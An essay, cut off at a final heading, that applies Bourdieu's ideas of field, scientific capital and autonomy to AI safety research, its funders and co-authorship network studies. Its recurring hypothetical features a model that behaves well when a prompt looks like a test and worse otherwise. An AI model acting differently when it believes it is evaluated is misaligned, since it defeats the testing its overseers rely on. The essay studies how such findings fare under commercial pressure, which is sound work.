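# Autonomy, scientific capital and commercial pressure in AI safety research

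## Bourdieu's idea of a scientific field and the main employers and funders in AI safety

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It covers alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims people intend for it), interpretability (working out how a trained model arrives at its outputs), evaluation (testing what a model can do and tends to do) and related work on governance. AI companies do or pay for much of it, and a few donors and governments pay for much of the rest. From the 1970s until his death, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002) worked on the problem of how scientists, who have careers, rivals and employers like everyone else, can arrive at truths that do not depend on any of these. He wrote about older sciences, but the problem applies to AI safety too. His answer depends on whose judgment a scientist has to satisfy.

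Suppose a researcher works on the safety team of a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. She is testing a model that the company plans to release next month, and she finds that it behaves well when a prompt looks like a test and noticeably worse otherwise. The company has already told customers that this model is its safest so far. She has written up the result and wants to publish it. Whose approval matters to her standing?

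A manager's approval matters to a safety researcher at an AI lab because he has a say in whether she keeps her job, how much computing power she gets and whether her paper is published. But his approval doesn't make her a good researcher. If her experiment is sound, people at rival labs and universities will try it on other models, cite it and argue about it, and she will gain a reputation that she can take to her next employer. Other people's approval is harder to classify, such as that of a government official who would like to see the data, a donor who could pay her to continue the work elsewhere, or a journalist who would run the story tomorrow. All these people may want different things from her. How much she loses by disappointing any one of them depends in good part on how her profession is organized, which Bourdieu's vocabulary can help describe.

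### Field and scientific capital

A field, in Bourdieu's sense, is a social space with its own stakes and rules, in which people compete for a form of standing that only the field can give. *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès* (Bourdieu, 1975) defines the scientific field as both a system of objective relations between social positions and the site of a competition for scientific authority. The relations are objective in that they hold whether or not the people ever meet. A famous laboratory affects what a doctoral student on another continent thinks worth studying, even if nobody there has heard of the student. Bourdieu defined scientific authority as the recognised capacity to speak and act legitimately in matters of science, and he insisted that technical ability and social power are inseparable in it.

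On this account, science differs from most other fields in its clientele. Scientists in a well-developed field offer their results to other scientists, since only they can assess them. These colleagues are also competitors for recognition, so they are the least likely to accept a result on trust. Appealing to the public instead does not help. Bourdieu (1976), in *El campo científico*, borrowed an example from the physicist Fred Reif. Physicists who hurried their discoveries into the *New York Times* drew the disapproval of their colleagues, and the editor of the American physicists' journal announced that he would reject any article whose content had already appeared in the daily press. If AI safety worked like the physics of that period, which is very uncertain, press coverage could help a researcher warn the public but would not improve her scientific reputation and might damage it.

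Bourdieu used "capital" to mean any resource that people can accumulate and that gives them an advantage in a field. He wrote in a course summary for the Collège de France that there are as many kinds of capital as there are fields. Scientific capital is a researcher's standing in a scientific field. In *El oficio de científico*, the Spanish edition of his last lecture course, *Science of Science and Reflexivity*, Bourdieu (2003) compared it to credit, because it lasts only as long as other people are willing to extend it.

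In *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason*, Bourdieu (1991) divides scientific capital into two components. Peer recognition is the standing that competent competitors give a researcher for contributions to knowledge, such as solving a problem they also consider real. Institutional power is the standing that comes from controlling jobs, budgets, equipment and committees, and a researcher holds it by appointment.

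In the lectures, Bourdieu retold a story that shows why a scientist may need both kinds of scientific capital. Jean Thibaud, a young French physicist, came up with the method of the cyclotron, which accelerates protons with a fairly small apparatus. He lacked the means to develop it, and he had no backer like Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, who had the standing as a physicist to make others believe in a project and the administrative power to offer young researchers posts on it. Careers in AI safety also draw on both kinds of capital, though not always in the same proportions.

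In practice the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Scientists who judge a result usually know where its author works, and Bourdieu thought this knowledge always contaminates their judgment to some extent. The researcher's paper would carry the name of a famous company on its first page. Some readers would take it more seriously for that reason and others less, though the name would have nothing to do with the quality of the experiment.

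People with a great deal of scientific capital can influence what counts as good work, which is more consequential than winning particular arguments. Bourdieu's example was the heads of large research organisations, who tend to define proper science as work that requires a large research organisation. In his own discipline, sociology, that meant big sample surveys, statistical analysis and the staff to carry them out.

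Similarly, in AI, a company with an enormous stock of chips benefits if people believe that serious safety research means experiments on the newest and largest models. A university group with a small budget benefits if people value theory, or cheap experiments that anyone can repeat, just as much. People on both sides may be sincere, and one side may be right. But no neutral authority can settle the matter because, as Bourdieu observed, everyone competent to judge it also has a stake in the outcome.

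### Habitus

Bourdieu denied that scientists calculate what they will gain from every paper. He used the concept of habitus to explain how people can act in line with their position without calculating. Habitus is a set of dispositions, or habits of perception and judgment, that a person picks up through long practice and then applies without thinking.

In the lectures Bourdieu described the scientific habitus as a craft. A scientist relies on a feel for which problems are promising and which results look wrong, rather than consulting the rules of logic and experimental method. Similarly, an expert on paintings can often date a picture without being able to list the criteria. Bourdieu took that comparison from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that nobody can fully spell out the standards scientists use to evaluate one another's work. Bourdieu also noted that chemists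 often liken their work to cooking. The scientist's craft differs from the artist's mainly in containing more formal knowledge. A mathematician of twenty can know twenty centuries of mathematics because earlier mathematicians put their discoveries into a form that she could learn quickly.

The concept matters here because it suggests how an employer could influence research without giving orders. Suppose the researcher took her doctorate in a university department where everyone considered a result unfinished until it was published. Her colleague spent the same years at a software company, and he sees the same result as a defect to fix before launch. Both are doing what feels like competent work, and neither is suppressing anything or defying anyone. A company that hired mostly people like the colleague would publish fewer embarrassing findings, and an outsider looking for censorship would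 find no evidence of it.

Habitus is also the loosest of Bourdieu's concepts and the easiest to fit to any outcome after the fact. He used it to relate the different research subjects chosen by two French Nobel laureates in physics, Pierre-Gilles de Gennes and Claude Cohen-Tannoudji, to their different social origins, but warned his audience that the exercise was very risky and relied on crude indications. He added that a habitus is not a destiny. Such an explanation is weak without independent evidence about training and hiring.

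### Autonomy and heteronomy

Autonomy is the degree to which people in a field judge work by the field's own criteria rather than those of the market, the state, donors or a creed. Under heteronomy, by contrast, outside powers decide which questions, results and people count. When the outside power is the business interest of companies, this is called commercial heteronomy. A field can be more or less autonomous, and this changes over time. Bourdieu pointed out that astronomy in Copernicus's day had so little autonomy from the Church that a revolution in astronomy had to be a political revolution as well, because astronomers first had to claim the right to settle astronomical questions. He valued autonomy partly because he believed that criticism among equals improves knowledge when outsiders don't interfere.

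An autonomous scientist can still need a patron, but her autonomy depends on how much she has to concede to get the money. In the preface to the lectures, Bourdieu described researchers who follow the logic of their own work and concede to commercial demands only as much as they must to secure funding. He feared that these researchers were losing ground in medicine, biotechnology and genetics. Their peers still respected them, but public money was short, and large, almost industrial teams working towards profitable products were replacing them.

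He also gave an example of open conflict. At the end of 2000, an American company that made a vaccine intended to strengthen the body's defences against HIV tried to prevent the publication of a scientific article showing that the vaccine did not work. An AI company can more easily block an unwelcome result found by its own employee, because it can decline to approve the paper for publication.

### Two pictures of science that Bourdieu rejected

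Bourdieu objected to the picture of science as a harmonious community. The American sociologist Warren Hagstrom had defined the scientific community as a group whose members share a goal and a culture, and Bourdieu thought that this left out the conflict between them. Reif had described how a researcher is almost always upset to discover that someone else has just published the result he was about to reach. The problem is as interesting as it was the day before, but he also wanted to be the one who solved it. Bourdieu still thought that competitors need a common culture in order to compete, and that this culture gives them the means they use against each other, so he did not call science a war of all against all.

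Bourdieu was equally opposed to reducing science to outside interests. His example was the historian Franz Borkenau, who in 1934 traced the mechanistic philosophy of nature directly to the rise of manufacturing. Bourdieu called this a short circuit because it links the content of a theory to the economy without considering the field in between, where scientists had particular rivals and problems.

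People who discuss AI safety could make either mistake. They take Borkenau's short circuit if they dismiss a paper as marketing because a company paid for it, forgetting that its authors may care a good deal about the opinion of rivals who would be glad to find an error in it. Accepting the paper because it passed peer review, without asking who paid for it, assumes the harmonious community. Bourdieu's approach requires asking who the reviewers are, whom they work for and what they stand to gain or lose.

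### Four places where people do or pay for AI safety research

Frontier labs such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers. They also supply the models and the computing power to run experiments on them.

Donor-funded non-profits include METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their developers. Donors such as Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) give grants to organisations of this kind.

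Government institutes include the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both test advanced models. The states behind them supply legal authority, since only a state can compel a company to submit to a test, though it may choose not to.

Universities house groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mila in Montreal. They also grant degrees, which certify newcomers, and tenure, which protects established researchers from dismissal for unwelcome results.

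None of the four can easily do without the others. Companies can train frontier models, which universities can rarely afford to do, but they depend on universities to award doctorates and cannot force a rival to grant outsiders access. The researcher in the example might well have a degree from Berkeley and a former colleague at METR, and if she left the company over her paper, she would probably look for work in one of the other three places. How free she is to leave depends on whether people there would value her findings and whether their own funders would mind.

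### The central question

AI safety research has rather few employers and funders, and some of the largest are the companies whose products it examines. This raises the question of whether researchers can build standards of recognition that these organizations do not control. Such standards are the shared ways a field decides whose work is good, such as peer review, replication, prizes and citation.

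The answer also matters to people outside the profession. A legislator who wants to know whether a company should release a model cannot test it herself, and neither can the people who will use it. They have to rely on researchers, and they have to decide which ones to believe by their standing among other researchers. Bourdieu discussed a similar case, the American dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water, in which public health officials regarded themselves as the only competent party and accused the scientists who opposed them of straying outside their expertise. Bourdieu saw this claim to competence as political, because whoever was recognized as competent would exercise power over laypeople in the name of science. Being recognized as competent in AI safety brings a similar power, and the companies being judged pay many of the researchers who seek that recognition.

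The most informative cases will be those in which a sound result harms the researcher's employer or funder. If her competitors still respect her for it and she can keep working in the field, then that employer or funder does not control the field's standards, however much of the money it provides. Any count of such cases will be incomplete, because competitors never see the findings that companies withhold and so cannot respect the researchers for them.

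## What autonomy means and why it should improve research

It is a good sign for a field when a researcher publishes a sound result that goes against her employer's interests and keeps her competitors' respect. One such case doesn't prove much, since she may have had an unusual manager. To assess a whole field, an observer has to know what autonomy looks like from outside. The observer also needs a reason to want autonomy, because any profession with something to hide would ask outsiders to let its members judge one another.

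Bourdieu answered both problems with three marks of an autonomous field that recur in his work: it is hard to enter, it strongly refracts outside demands (translates them into its own terms), and its producers' main clients are their competitors.

### Entry price, refraction and competitors as clients

The entry price is the competence and commitment that newcomers must show before people in the field take them seriously. Bourdieu contrasted early experimental science with alchemy. Alchemists worked in secret, unchecked by anyone, while experimenters opened their laboratories to witnesses, although the witnesses who counted were experts. Science is still both public and selective. Anyone may read a paper in particle physics, but very few people could referee one.

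Entering a scientific field gets harder as knowledge accumulates, because newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. Bourdieu concluded that in a mature science the revolutionaries are usually the best-trained newcomers, since only they have the means to overturn an established theory.

Some obstacles to entry are not entry prices in this sense. If newcomers to AI safety needed a million dollars' worth of computing time before anyone would read their work, that requirement would test their backers' wealth rather than their own competence.

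Refraction is the translation of outside demands into a field's own terms. Politika's *Field*, an encyclopedia entry on Bourdieu's concept, traces the word to physics, where a ray of light changes direction as it passes from air into glass. Bourdieu's example was the theory of probability, which took problems from law, business and everyday life. One famous problem, from gambling, was how to divide the money when two players stake equal sums on who will be first to win three rounds, but have to stop when one leads by two rounds to one. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat treated this as a question about the rounds the players never played, and other mathematicians judged their answer. At most two rounds remain, and these can go four ways. The leader wins the match in three of them, so he should get three quarters of the money.

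In AI safety, the outside demand might come from a company that wants to know whether it can launch a model next week. If refraction is strong, researchers turn this demand into a question that their peers also want answered, such as whether the model can tell a test from ordinary use. When refraction is weak, they count the outputs that would embarrass the company and report the total as a safety score.

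In *Rethinking the Concept of Autonomy for the Sociology of Symbolic Goods*, Gisèle Sapiro treats the amount of translation as an indicator of a field's autonomy. She finds less translation in authoritarian regimes and in crises, when disputes inside a field follow people's relations with those in power.

A client, in Bourdieu's sense, is someone whose approval a producer needs to gain standing. This may not be the person who pays. Bourdieu held that scientists have few clients except their competitors, which is partly because entering a scientific field takes so much expertise that outsiders cannot follow the work. AI safety fits this description poorly, because an executive, official or journalist can read the summary of a model evaluation and quickly act on it. The evaluator can therefore gain influence without convincing any competitors.

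### What autonomy is not

Autonomy does not require the absence of outside money, as long as the paymaster has no say in which results are good.

A field's autonomy is also different from the academic freedom of its individual members. A tenured professor may write whatever she likes, including books that her colleagues consider worthless, without this making her field autonomous. A junior physicist on a two-year contract has little personal freedom, but she may work in a field where only physicists judge physics. Sapiro draws on the sociologist Eliot Freidson, who separated control over the content of one's work from control over its economic conditions. He argued that even in the Soviet Union, doctors had some control over the content of their work.

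Autonomy also differs from political neutrality, though people confuse the two. Sapiro's research on French writers under the German occupation illustrates the difference. The *Nouvelle revue française*, a literary magazine that resumed publication on the German ambassador's initiative, professed that art was independent of circumstances, but it excluded former contributors because they were Jewish, communist or opposed to the Nazis. Meanwhile, a clandestine committee set up by the Communist Party defended the principle of judging literature as literature. Scientists may likewise have to take a political position to protect their right to judge scientific work, and a researcher who avoids politics may already have accepted someone else's judgment.

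Finally, autonomy does not guarantee truth. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift for decades after he proposed it in 1912, although no government or company had much reason to oppose it. A heteronomous organisation can also be right. For example, a company's marketing department may correctly call a model safe.

### Bourdieu's argument from competition to knowledge

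If autonomous fields can be wrong, why prefer them? Robert Merton, the American sociologist, had stressed scientists' norms, such as disinterestedness. Bourdieu wanted an explanation that would also work for vain and ambitious people. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A scientist's competitors judge her work.
2. They have the skill to find its faults and a motive to look for them.
3. They accept only arguments and evidence as weapons.
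4. Therefore a scientist who wants standing, for whatever reason, has to produce claims that survive expert criticism.

Bourdieu compared the result to a republic in which "citizens are virtuous because they have a vested interest in virtue." Each scientist may be pursuing her own reputation, but she can earn it only by doing work that is useful to the others.

If the argument works, it explains both how selfish competition can lead to knowledge and how outside money can do harm. A funder who can make a researcher's reputation directly lets her avoid answering her critics. But each step of the argument is open to an objection.

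### Outsiders sometimes know better

Competing researchers are not always the best judges of each other's work. *Impure Science* (1996), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, describes how AIDS activists changed medical research in the United States. In the late 1980s, researchers preferred to test drugs on patients who were taking no other medicines, because this made the data easier to interpret. The activists replied that desperate patients would take other drugs anyway and hide it, and that doctors would learn little about the patients they actually treated from a trial limited to simple cases. They persuaded some researchers and eventually won seats on the committees that planned the trials.

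A defender of Bourdieu can answer that the activists had stopped being outsiders, because they had gained the competence the field requires for entry, though by an unusual route. They taught themselves virology and statistics, argued with researchers in the researchers' own terms, and found allies among statisticians who already had similar doubts.

Someone might reasonably object that this answer is only half right. The activists also demonstrated in the streets, and without the demonstrations the researchers might never have listened.

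They also knew things from being patients that no training in virology could have taught them. Bourdieu's first step therefore holds only in a weaker form. Competent peers may make the final judgment on a result, but other people need a way to raise objections that those peers must answer.

### Rivals can share a mistake

Even skilled and motivated critics will miss a fault if they all share the assumption behind it. Bourdieu used the term doxa for beliefs that opponents share without noticing them, and he thought that these restrict thought more radically than any orthodoxy because nobody thinks of disputing them. Two groups of AI evaluators might argue for years about how to score a test that companies run before launch. If both assume that such a test can predict what a model does a year later, their rivalry will never expose a fault in that assumption.

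His reply relies on newcomers with unusual backgrounds. Gustav Fechner, Sigmund Freud and Émile Durkheim each brought demanding training from a prestigious discipline into a less respected area and used it to found something new. These examples are encouraging, but a field has to let such people in. High entry requirements make critics more skilled but also tend to make them more alike, since they have all spent years learning to see problems in the same way.

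The motive to criticise is also uneven. A scientist will check a rival's result if it blocks her own work, but she gains little from repeating a dull experiment that nobody disputes, so competition leaves many claims untested.

### Equipment is a weapon too

Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's *Laboratory Life* (1979), based on Latour's stay at the Salk Institute in California, describes a cycle of credibility. A scientist uses her reputation to get a grant and spends the grant on equipment. The equipment yields data, which she turns into arguments and then articles. If colleagues find the articles credible, her reputation grows and she can apply for a larger grant. Money and apparatus also help scientists win arguments. The hormone researchers in the book needed brain tissue from enormous numbers of slaughtered animals to isolate a tiny quantity of one substance, and a sceptic without a comparable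 supply was in a poor position to contradict them.

Bourdieu did not think that scientists compete on equal terms. He could defend his argument by saying that equipment counts only through the evidence it produces, so a rich laboratory with bad data still loses. But the argument, as he stated it, requires that competing scientists face the same obstacles. He quoted the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who observed that even scientists who refuse to talk to each other get their supplies from the same market.

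Frontier AI research often fails to meet this condition. If a company reports an experiment on a model that only its own staff can examine, its rivals can criticise the write-up but cannot repeat the experiment. Anyone who uses Bourdieu's argument to defend peer judgment in AI safety first has to show that the peers have access to the models.

### Surviving criticism and being true

Even if all the premises hold, they imply only that successful claims survive criticism. Whether those claims are true depends on the kind of criticism. A guild of astrologers could have difficult examinations, no outside funding and members who fiercely correct one another's horoscopes. It would then have the three marks of autonomy, but its members would still be unable to predict anyone's future.

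Bourdieu described competition of the right kind as both necessary and sufficient for turning a struggle of interests into rational debate. He could exclude astrologers because he required competitors to use all the available scientific resources. But his argument then depends largely on what counts as "scientific", and the social organisation of the field no longer explains by itself why its members learn anything.

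A better defence starts from his contrast between science and philosophy. Believers and atheists have coexisted for centuries, he noted, but supporters of two incompatible theories cannot coexist indefinitely in a developed science. Something, usually an experiment or a proof, must be able to eliminate one of the theories. Autonomy helps by preventing a patron from protecting the losing theory.

On this reading, the argument is strongest for questions that evidence can settle, such as whether a particular model behaves differently during tests. It is harder to settle in advance whether people could control a system far more capable than themselves, so a researcher's standing among experts on that question is weaker evidence that the researcher is right.

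### Four test cases

State-funded physics shows why the source of a field's money is a poor guide to its autonomy. Governments pay for the largest instruments, and in 1993 the US Congress cancelled a giant particle accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, after construction had begun. Congress prevented physicists from doing certain experiments, but it did not tell them which theories to believe. Physics funded this way is highly autonomous in its judgments and less so in its choice of projects. Sapiro gives a similar example from French universities, where professors are civil servants but peers, not administrative superiors, evaluate them.

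A company scientist who publishes a result her employer dislikes is a harder case, because autonomy is a property of fields and she is one person. Her paper shows that she was willing to publish and that the company either allowed it, perhaps to gain a reputation for candour, or failed to stop it. Other researchers' reactions are better evidence of the field's autonomy. The field has rewarded her if they cite the result, repeat it and would hire her, but not if they admire the paper privately and advise their students never to do the same.

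A self-funded group whose members read only each other's work looks autonomous by every measure. It owes nothing to outside donors, it may demand years of study from newcomers, and its members write for each other. Critics have complained that the rationalist community is insular in this way. Monika Krause's *How Fields Vary* quotes Bourdieu's warning that autonomy can lead to an "egoistic" closing in on the interests of those inside.

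Whether such a group is autonomous depends on whether newcomers earn a hearing through competence or through shared belief. If a competent newcomer can gain standing by criticising the founding beliefs well, the group is a small autonomous field, though still one with few critics. The group is heteronomous, even if it is financially independent, if newcomers must share those beliefs before anyone will listen, because their work is then judged by a creed.

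Sapiro reports a scheme by the sociologist Terence Johnson in which producers have weak autonomy under patronage, because the patron defines what he wants from them. A university laboratory funded by one sponsor is in a slightly different position, since journals and rival laboratories still assess its papers. But the sponsor can decline to renew the grant, and a director with ten salaries to pay may drop a risky project before the sponsor has heard of it. The laboratory can therefore publish excellent work even though its choice of topics is heteronomous. Its university affiliation doesn't show how good the work is or how the topics were chosen.

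### Autonomous from whom?

These cases are hard to place on a single scale from dependent to independent. Krause argues that fields differ in the kind of autonomy they have as well as the degree. She cites Rodney Benson's comparison of French and American journalism, in which French journalists are closer to politics than American journalists but better insulated from economic pressure. It would be odd to ask which group is more autonomous without saying whether that means from politics or from the market.

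A new dependency can increase autonomy. Krause notes that growing markets for news and advertising helped journalists escape political patrons. In another period, political regulation protected them from the market. An AI safety group that replaces a company grant with a government contract may gain freedom to criticise the company and lose some freedom to criticise the government. Whether the group becomes more autonomous overall depends on what it studies.

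Pressure can also come from the public. Krause cites Michael Schudson's view that a democrat should not want journalism to be as closed to outsiders as mathematics or poetry. The activists in Epstein's study exerted popular pressure, which differs from pressure by a minister or an investor, even if researchers resent all three equally.

Krause adds that there are differences within fields, including whether scientific capital is spread widely or concentrated in a few institutions. In economics, Marion Fourcade found that the top American departments produce most of the authoritative work and exercise considerable control over the rest of the profession. Agreement is separate from concentration, because a strong hierarchy may fail to produce consensus and people may agree without being forced to. So when AI safety researchers agree about a method, we cannot tell from their agreement alone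 whether the evidence persuaded them or a few large employers set the terms.

American social scientists rarely cite foreign work, which makes them very independent of colleagues abroad. Krause points out that this independence does not make them any freer from American political or economic forces.

Outsiders may also leave a field alone because they don't care about it. Bourdieu suspected that the purest sciences and arts owe some of their freedom to this indifference, and he called formalism a gilded cage for people who may say anything as long as they say nothing essential. AI safety researchers can't count on being ignored, since their findings bear on products and laws. A purely theoretical group might have more autonomy than one that tests commercial models, but less effect on what companies do.

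### Four observable tests

The definition is more useful when an outsider can check whether a field meets it. Four tests follow from the argument, and a field can pass some of them and fail others.

A list of the people who review papers, award prizes and decide on appointments, together with their employers and funders, can help show how autonomous a field is. Competent judges with different employers and funders are a good sign. A long list of reviewers is less reassuring if one company or donor supports most of them.

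One way to see who picks the problems is to compare what researchers work on before and after a large funder changes its priorities. Some change is normal because money makes new work possible. Refraction is weak if the funder's vocabulary and success measures reappear unchanged in the research, and stronger if researchers reformulate the problem and sometimes conclude that the funder had asked the wrong question.

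One way to test whether unwelcome results earn standing is to find sound results that harmed an employer or funder and follow their authors for several years. Citations, replications and later jobs are all relevant. Praise from the funder's commercial rivals counts for less, since they have their own reasons to welcome the result. It helps to compare these authors with others who published equally good work that offended nobody.

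Money always buys some advantages, including equipment and time, but a field's autonomy depends partly on whether money can also buy peer recognition without a contribution that competitors respect. One could look at how colleagues respond when a rich organisation publishes a weak paper, or when a poor one publishes a strong paper. If they ignore the weak paper and take up the strong one, money does not easily buy recognition, and researchers keep some control over the standing they give one another.

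## Whether AI safety is one field or a space between several

Only a field can be autonomous in Bourdieu's sense, so these tests apply to AI safety only if it is a field or contains one. The shared name isn't enough to establish either. Aviation safety, for example, employs metallurgists, air traffic controllers and insurance lawyers, who all want fewer crashes but would have trouble judging one another's work.

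AI safety is a field only if its members agree on what is worth competing for. They also need some boundary, even a disputed one, between people whose judgment counts and everyone else. The standing a researcher earns in one part of AI safety must also have some value in the other parts.

In *An Invitation to Reflexive Sociology* (1992), Bourdieu told his co-author Loïc Wacquant that a field ends where its effects end, and that only empirical research can locate this point. He seriously doubted that the choirs, theatre groups and reading clubs of an American state form a field. He thought the major American universities probably do, because their positions relative to one another affect what happens inside each of them.

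Bourdieu added that identifying a field and identifying the kinds of capital that work in it are the same task. This suggests checking whether a reputation earned in one part of AI safety counts in the others. Suppose the researcher at the frontier lab publishes her unwelcome finding about the company's new model. If her standing rises among interpretability researchers at Berkeley, evaluators at the UK's AI Security Institute and governance scholars who have never trained a model, these groups probably belong to one field. If only other evaluators care, there may be several fields, or none.

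### The case for a discipline

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider it clear that AI safety is a discipline. They use "discipline" and "field" interchangeably for any recognisably cohesive community of researchers who study a subject. They are probably right by that standard, but it is much looser than Bourdieu's.

"What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?" observes that there is no consensus on which research belongs to AI safety. It proposes the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but often don't act on it. A study of racial bias in hiring software meets the definition as well as a study of deceptive models does, yet people in AI safety often treat work on bias as marginal.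 Some reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, and others think of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

Whether AI safety is one field has practical consequences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a discipline affect what its members read, whom they work with, how they evaluate research and which of them the public regards as experts.

Bourdieu would have expected the dispute, since he thought that people in a field always contest its boundary. A catastrophic-risk researcher who argues that only work like hers is real safety research may be sincere, but she is also raising the value of her own work. The dispute does not by itself show that AI safety is a field. People fight over admission because it brings benefits, but those can include a grant or an invitation to testify, which people may want without caring what anyone else inside thinks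 of their work.

The Safety Conception defines AI safety by an aim, but a field in Bourdieu's sense depends on who can judge whom, so this definition doesn't help decide whether AI safety is one field. A lawyer who drafts liability rules and a mathematician who proves theorems about learning algorithms may both want to reduce harm from AI, but neither could referee the other's work.

### The case for a space between fields

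In "Spaces Between Fields", a chapter of *Bourdieu and Historical Analysis* (2013), the sociologist Gil Eyal argues that the boundary between established fields can be a space in its own right. The people in it claim similar expertise but come from different professions and organisations, which have their own goals and ways of judging.

Thomas Medvetz, another sociologist, developed a similar account of American think tanks, using archives, interviews and a database of experts' careers. In *Hybrid intellectuals*, Medvetz (2006) called them a "proto-field" that links academic life, politics, business and journalism. Their experts have no settled role of their own, so they borrow from the roles of the scholar, the policymaker, the entrepreneur and the journalist. He later argued that this ambiguity gives think tanks their influence. According to On Think Tanks' *Book Review*, his argument is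 that think tanks create this in-between position themselves, for example by claiming academic qualifications while rejecting the academic style.

According to Medvetz, think tanks give up independence in exchange for this influence. In *The Think Tank Scholar*, an interview with Till Bruckner (2015), he conceded that academics also follow fashions and feel political pressure. But academics can use collective standards of judgment, above all peer review, to free themselves from some outside constraints, and think tanks have no filter as powerful.

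The comparison with think tanks fits part of AI safety well. Like think tanks, METR and Redwood Research depend on donors and produce work that companies and officials can use. But much of their research consists of experiments, which are usually easier to challenge than a policy brief because competent rivals can try to repeat them if they can get access to the model.

AI research as a whole may also lie between fields. For *The benefits of being between (many) fields*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025) interviewed 90 academics affiliated with AI research organisations in Britain, the United States and Australia. They found no shared definition of AI and argue that researchers benefit from the vagueness because it helps them move between disciplines and sectors.

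However, not everyone can pass as an AI researcher. Berman and colleagues found that, for people without formal qualifications, legitimacy depends on affiliation with an organisation respected in many fields. Applied work also helps, since it can satisfy government funders, companies, journalists and academic journals. They did not study AI safety in particular, but if the same holds there, working for a famous employer may partly replace the judgment of competent peers.

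### Who writes with whom in AI safety

*What holds AI safety together?* (2026), a post by social science doctoral students, tries to map AI safety more directly. The students wanted to capture what practitioners regard as the canon, so they chose papers by hand. They started from landmark papers and looked for others on X, on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and through Google Scholar searches for prominent researchers. They checked their choices against four reading lists: LessWrong's selection of its best posts on AI safety, recommendations from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Boaz Barak's syllabus at Harvard and the references in Dan Hendrycks's textbook. They ended up with 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

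The students drew a tie between every two authors of a paper and gave it a weight of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors, so ties are weaker on papers with more authors. They attribute this weighting to the physicist Mark Newman, but Newman divided by n − 1 itself, so that each author's ties from one paper add up to 1. With the square root, each author on a two-person paper gets one tie of 1, while each author on a 101-person paper gets a hundred ties of 0.1, which add up to 10. Papers with very long author lists, which are common at frontier labs, therefore still weigh more than others.

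For institutions, the tie from a joint paper is ln(1 + ab), where a and b are the numbers of authors from each institution. A paper with five authors from each gives a tie of about 3.3, and a paper with nine authors from one institution and a single author from the other gives about 2.3.

Over 95% of the authors and 95.6% of the institutions belong to a single connected network. Elite universities dominate the top of the ranking by eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions with strong ties to other well-connected institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more papers than any other institution but rank much lower because their researchers collaborate less with outsiders.

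The students also ranked individuals by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two others. Authors with several affiliations make up less than 10% of the total but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of centrality. Most of them changed sector mid-career. The students conclude that AI safety looks less like a unified field than a trading zone, where institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy without encroaching on one another's autonomy.

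The figures on affiliations seem inconsistent. Ten per cent of 1,815 authors is about 180 people, who cannot make up 60% of a group larger than about 300, but a top quarter would normally contain about 450. The likely explanation is that most authors appear on only one paper, connect nobody who wasn't already connected, and tie at a score of zero. An author would then generally need at least two papers both to score above zero and to show two affiliations, so movers would look somewhat important even if moving made no difference. It would be fairer to compare them with people who wrote equally many papers but did not move.

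Readers of the post had a more basic objection to the sample. One pointed out that a single fellowship programme, MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, had contributed to about 185 papers. Such programmes borrow their mentors from other institutions, so the sample might make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed this was possible and added that fellows might list their graduate programmes as their affiliations.

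Another reader objected that the corpus reflects what a few people and forums treat as canon. About 5,000 papers cite just one of the 200, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The students replied that every hand-picked sample is opinionated, and that they had avoided keywords because they feared distorting a fragmented area. They plan to try a larger corpus and a comparison case from outside AI safety. Until then, it is hard to say whether the pattern they found is unusual, since people who change jobs probably connect institutions in most sciences.

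### How far apart safety and ethics are

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. Many of the matching papers were irrelevant, and a language model was used to remove them. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% only ethics keywords and 9.5% both.

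They then studied the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of the co-authorship ties joined people on the same side, significantly more than in comparison networks with shuffled labels or randomly rewired ties. This is the main evidence for what they call a schism.

Roytburg and Miller describe these ties as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but they must have assigned at least some mixed authors to one side. About 17% of the ties link the two sides, and a paper written by a pure safety researcher and a pure ethics researcher would count in both their records, so at least one of them would no longer be pure. By Roytburg and Miller's own count, 51% of these authors are mixed, though this figure may be too high because one stray keyword can make an author mixed. Even so, the 83.1% is better evidence that people write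 with others of similar interests than that safety and ethics are separate communities that rarely collaborate.

The result also depends on how the study separates safety from ethics. Its keyword list puts "AI governance" and "AI regulation" under ethics, although many people who work on these subjects consider themselves part of AI safety. Any keyword study has to settle this disputed boundary before it can measure the gap.

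Their other findings suggest a modest gap. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure is 52.9% when the labels are random, so a few prolific people would dominate the paths in either case. Without these authors, the share of paths that run through the top 1% drops to zero, as it does in the randomised networks. *Closing the Gap* (2026), by the blogger bradleclerc, wrongly describes this as connectivity between the communities dropping to zero.

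About 16.9% of pairs consisting of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with an expected 21.5%. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. Because ethics researchers are slightly less connected to each other than to safety researchers, ethics research looks more scattered than isolated from safety research. Roytburg and Miller left out journals, preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears.

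### What follows for independence

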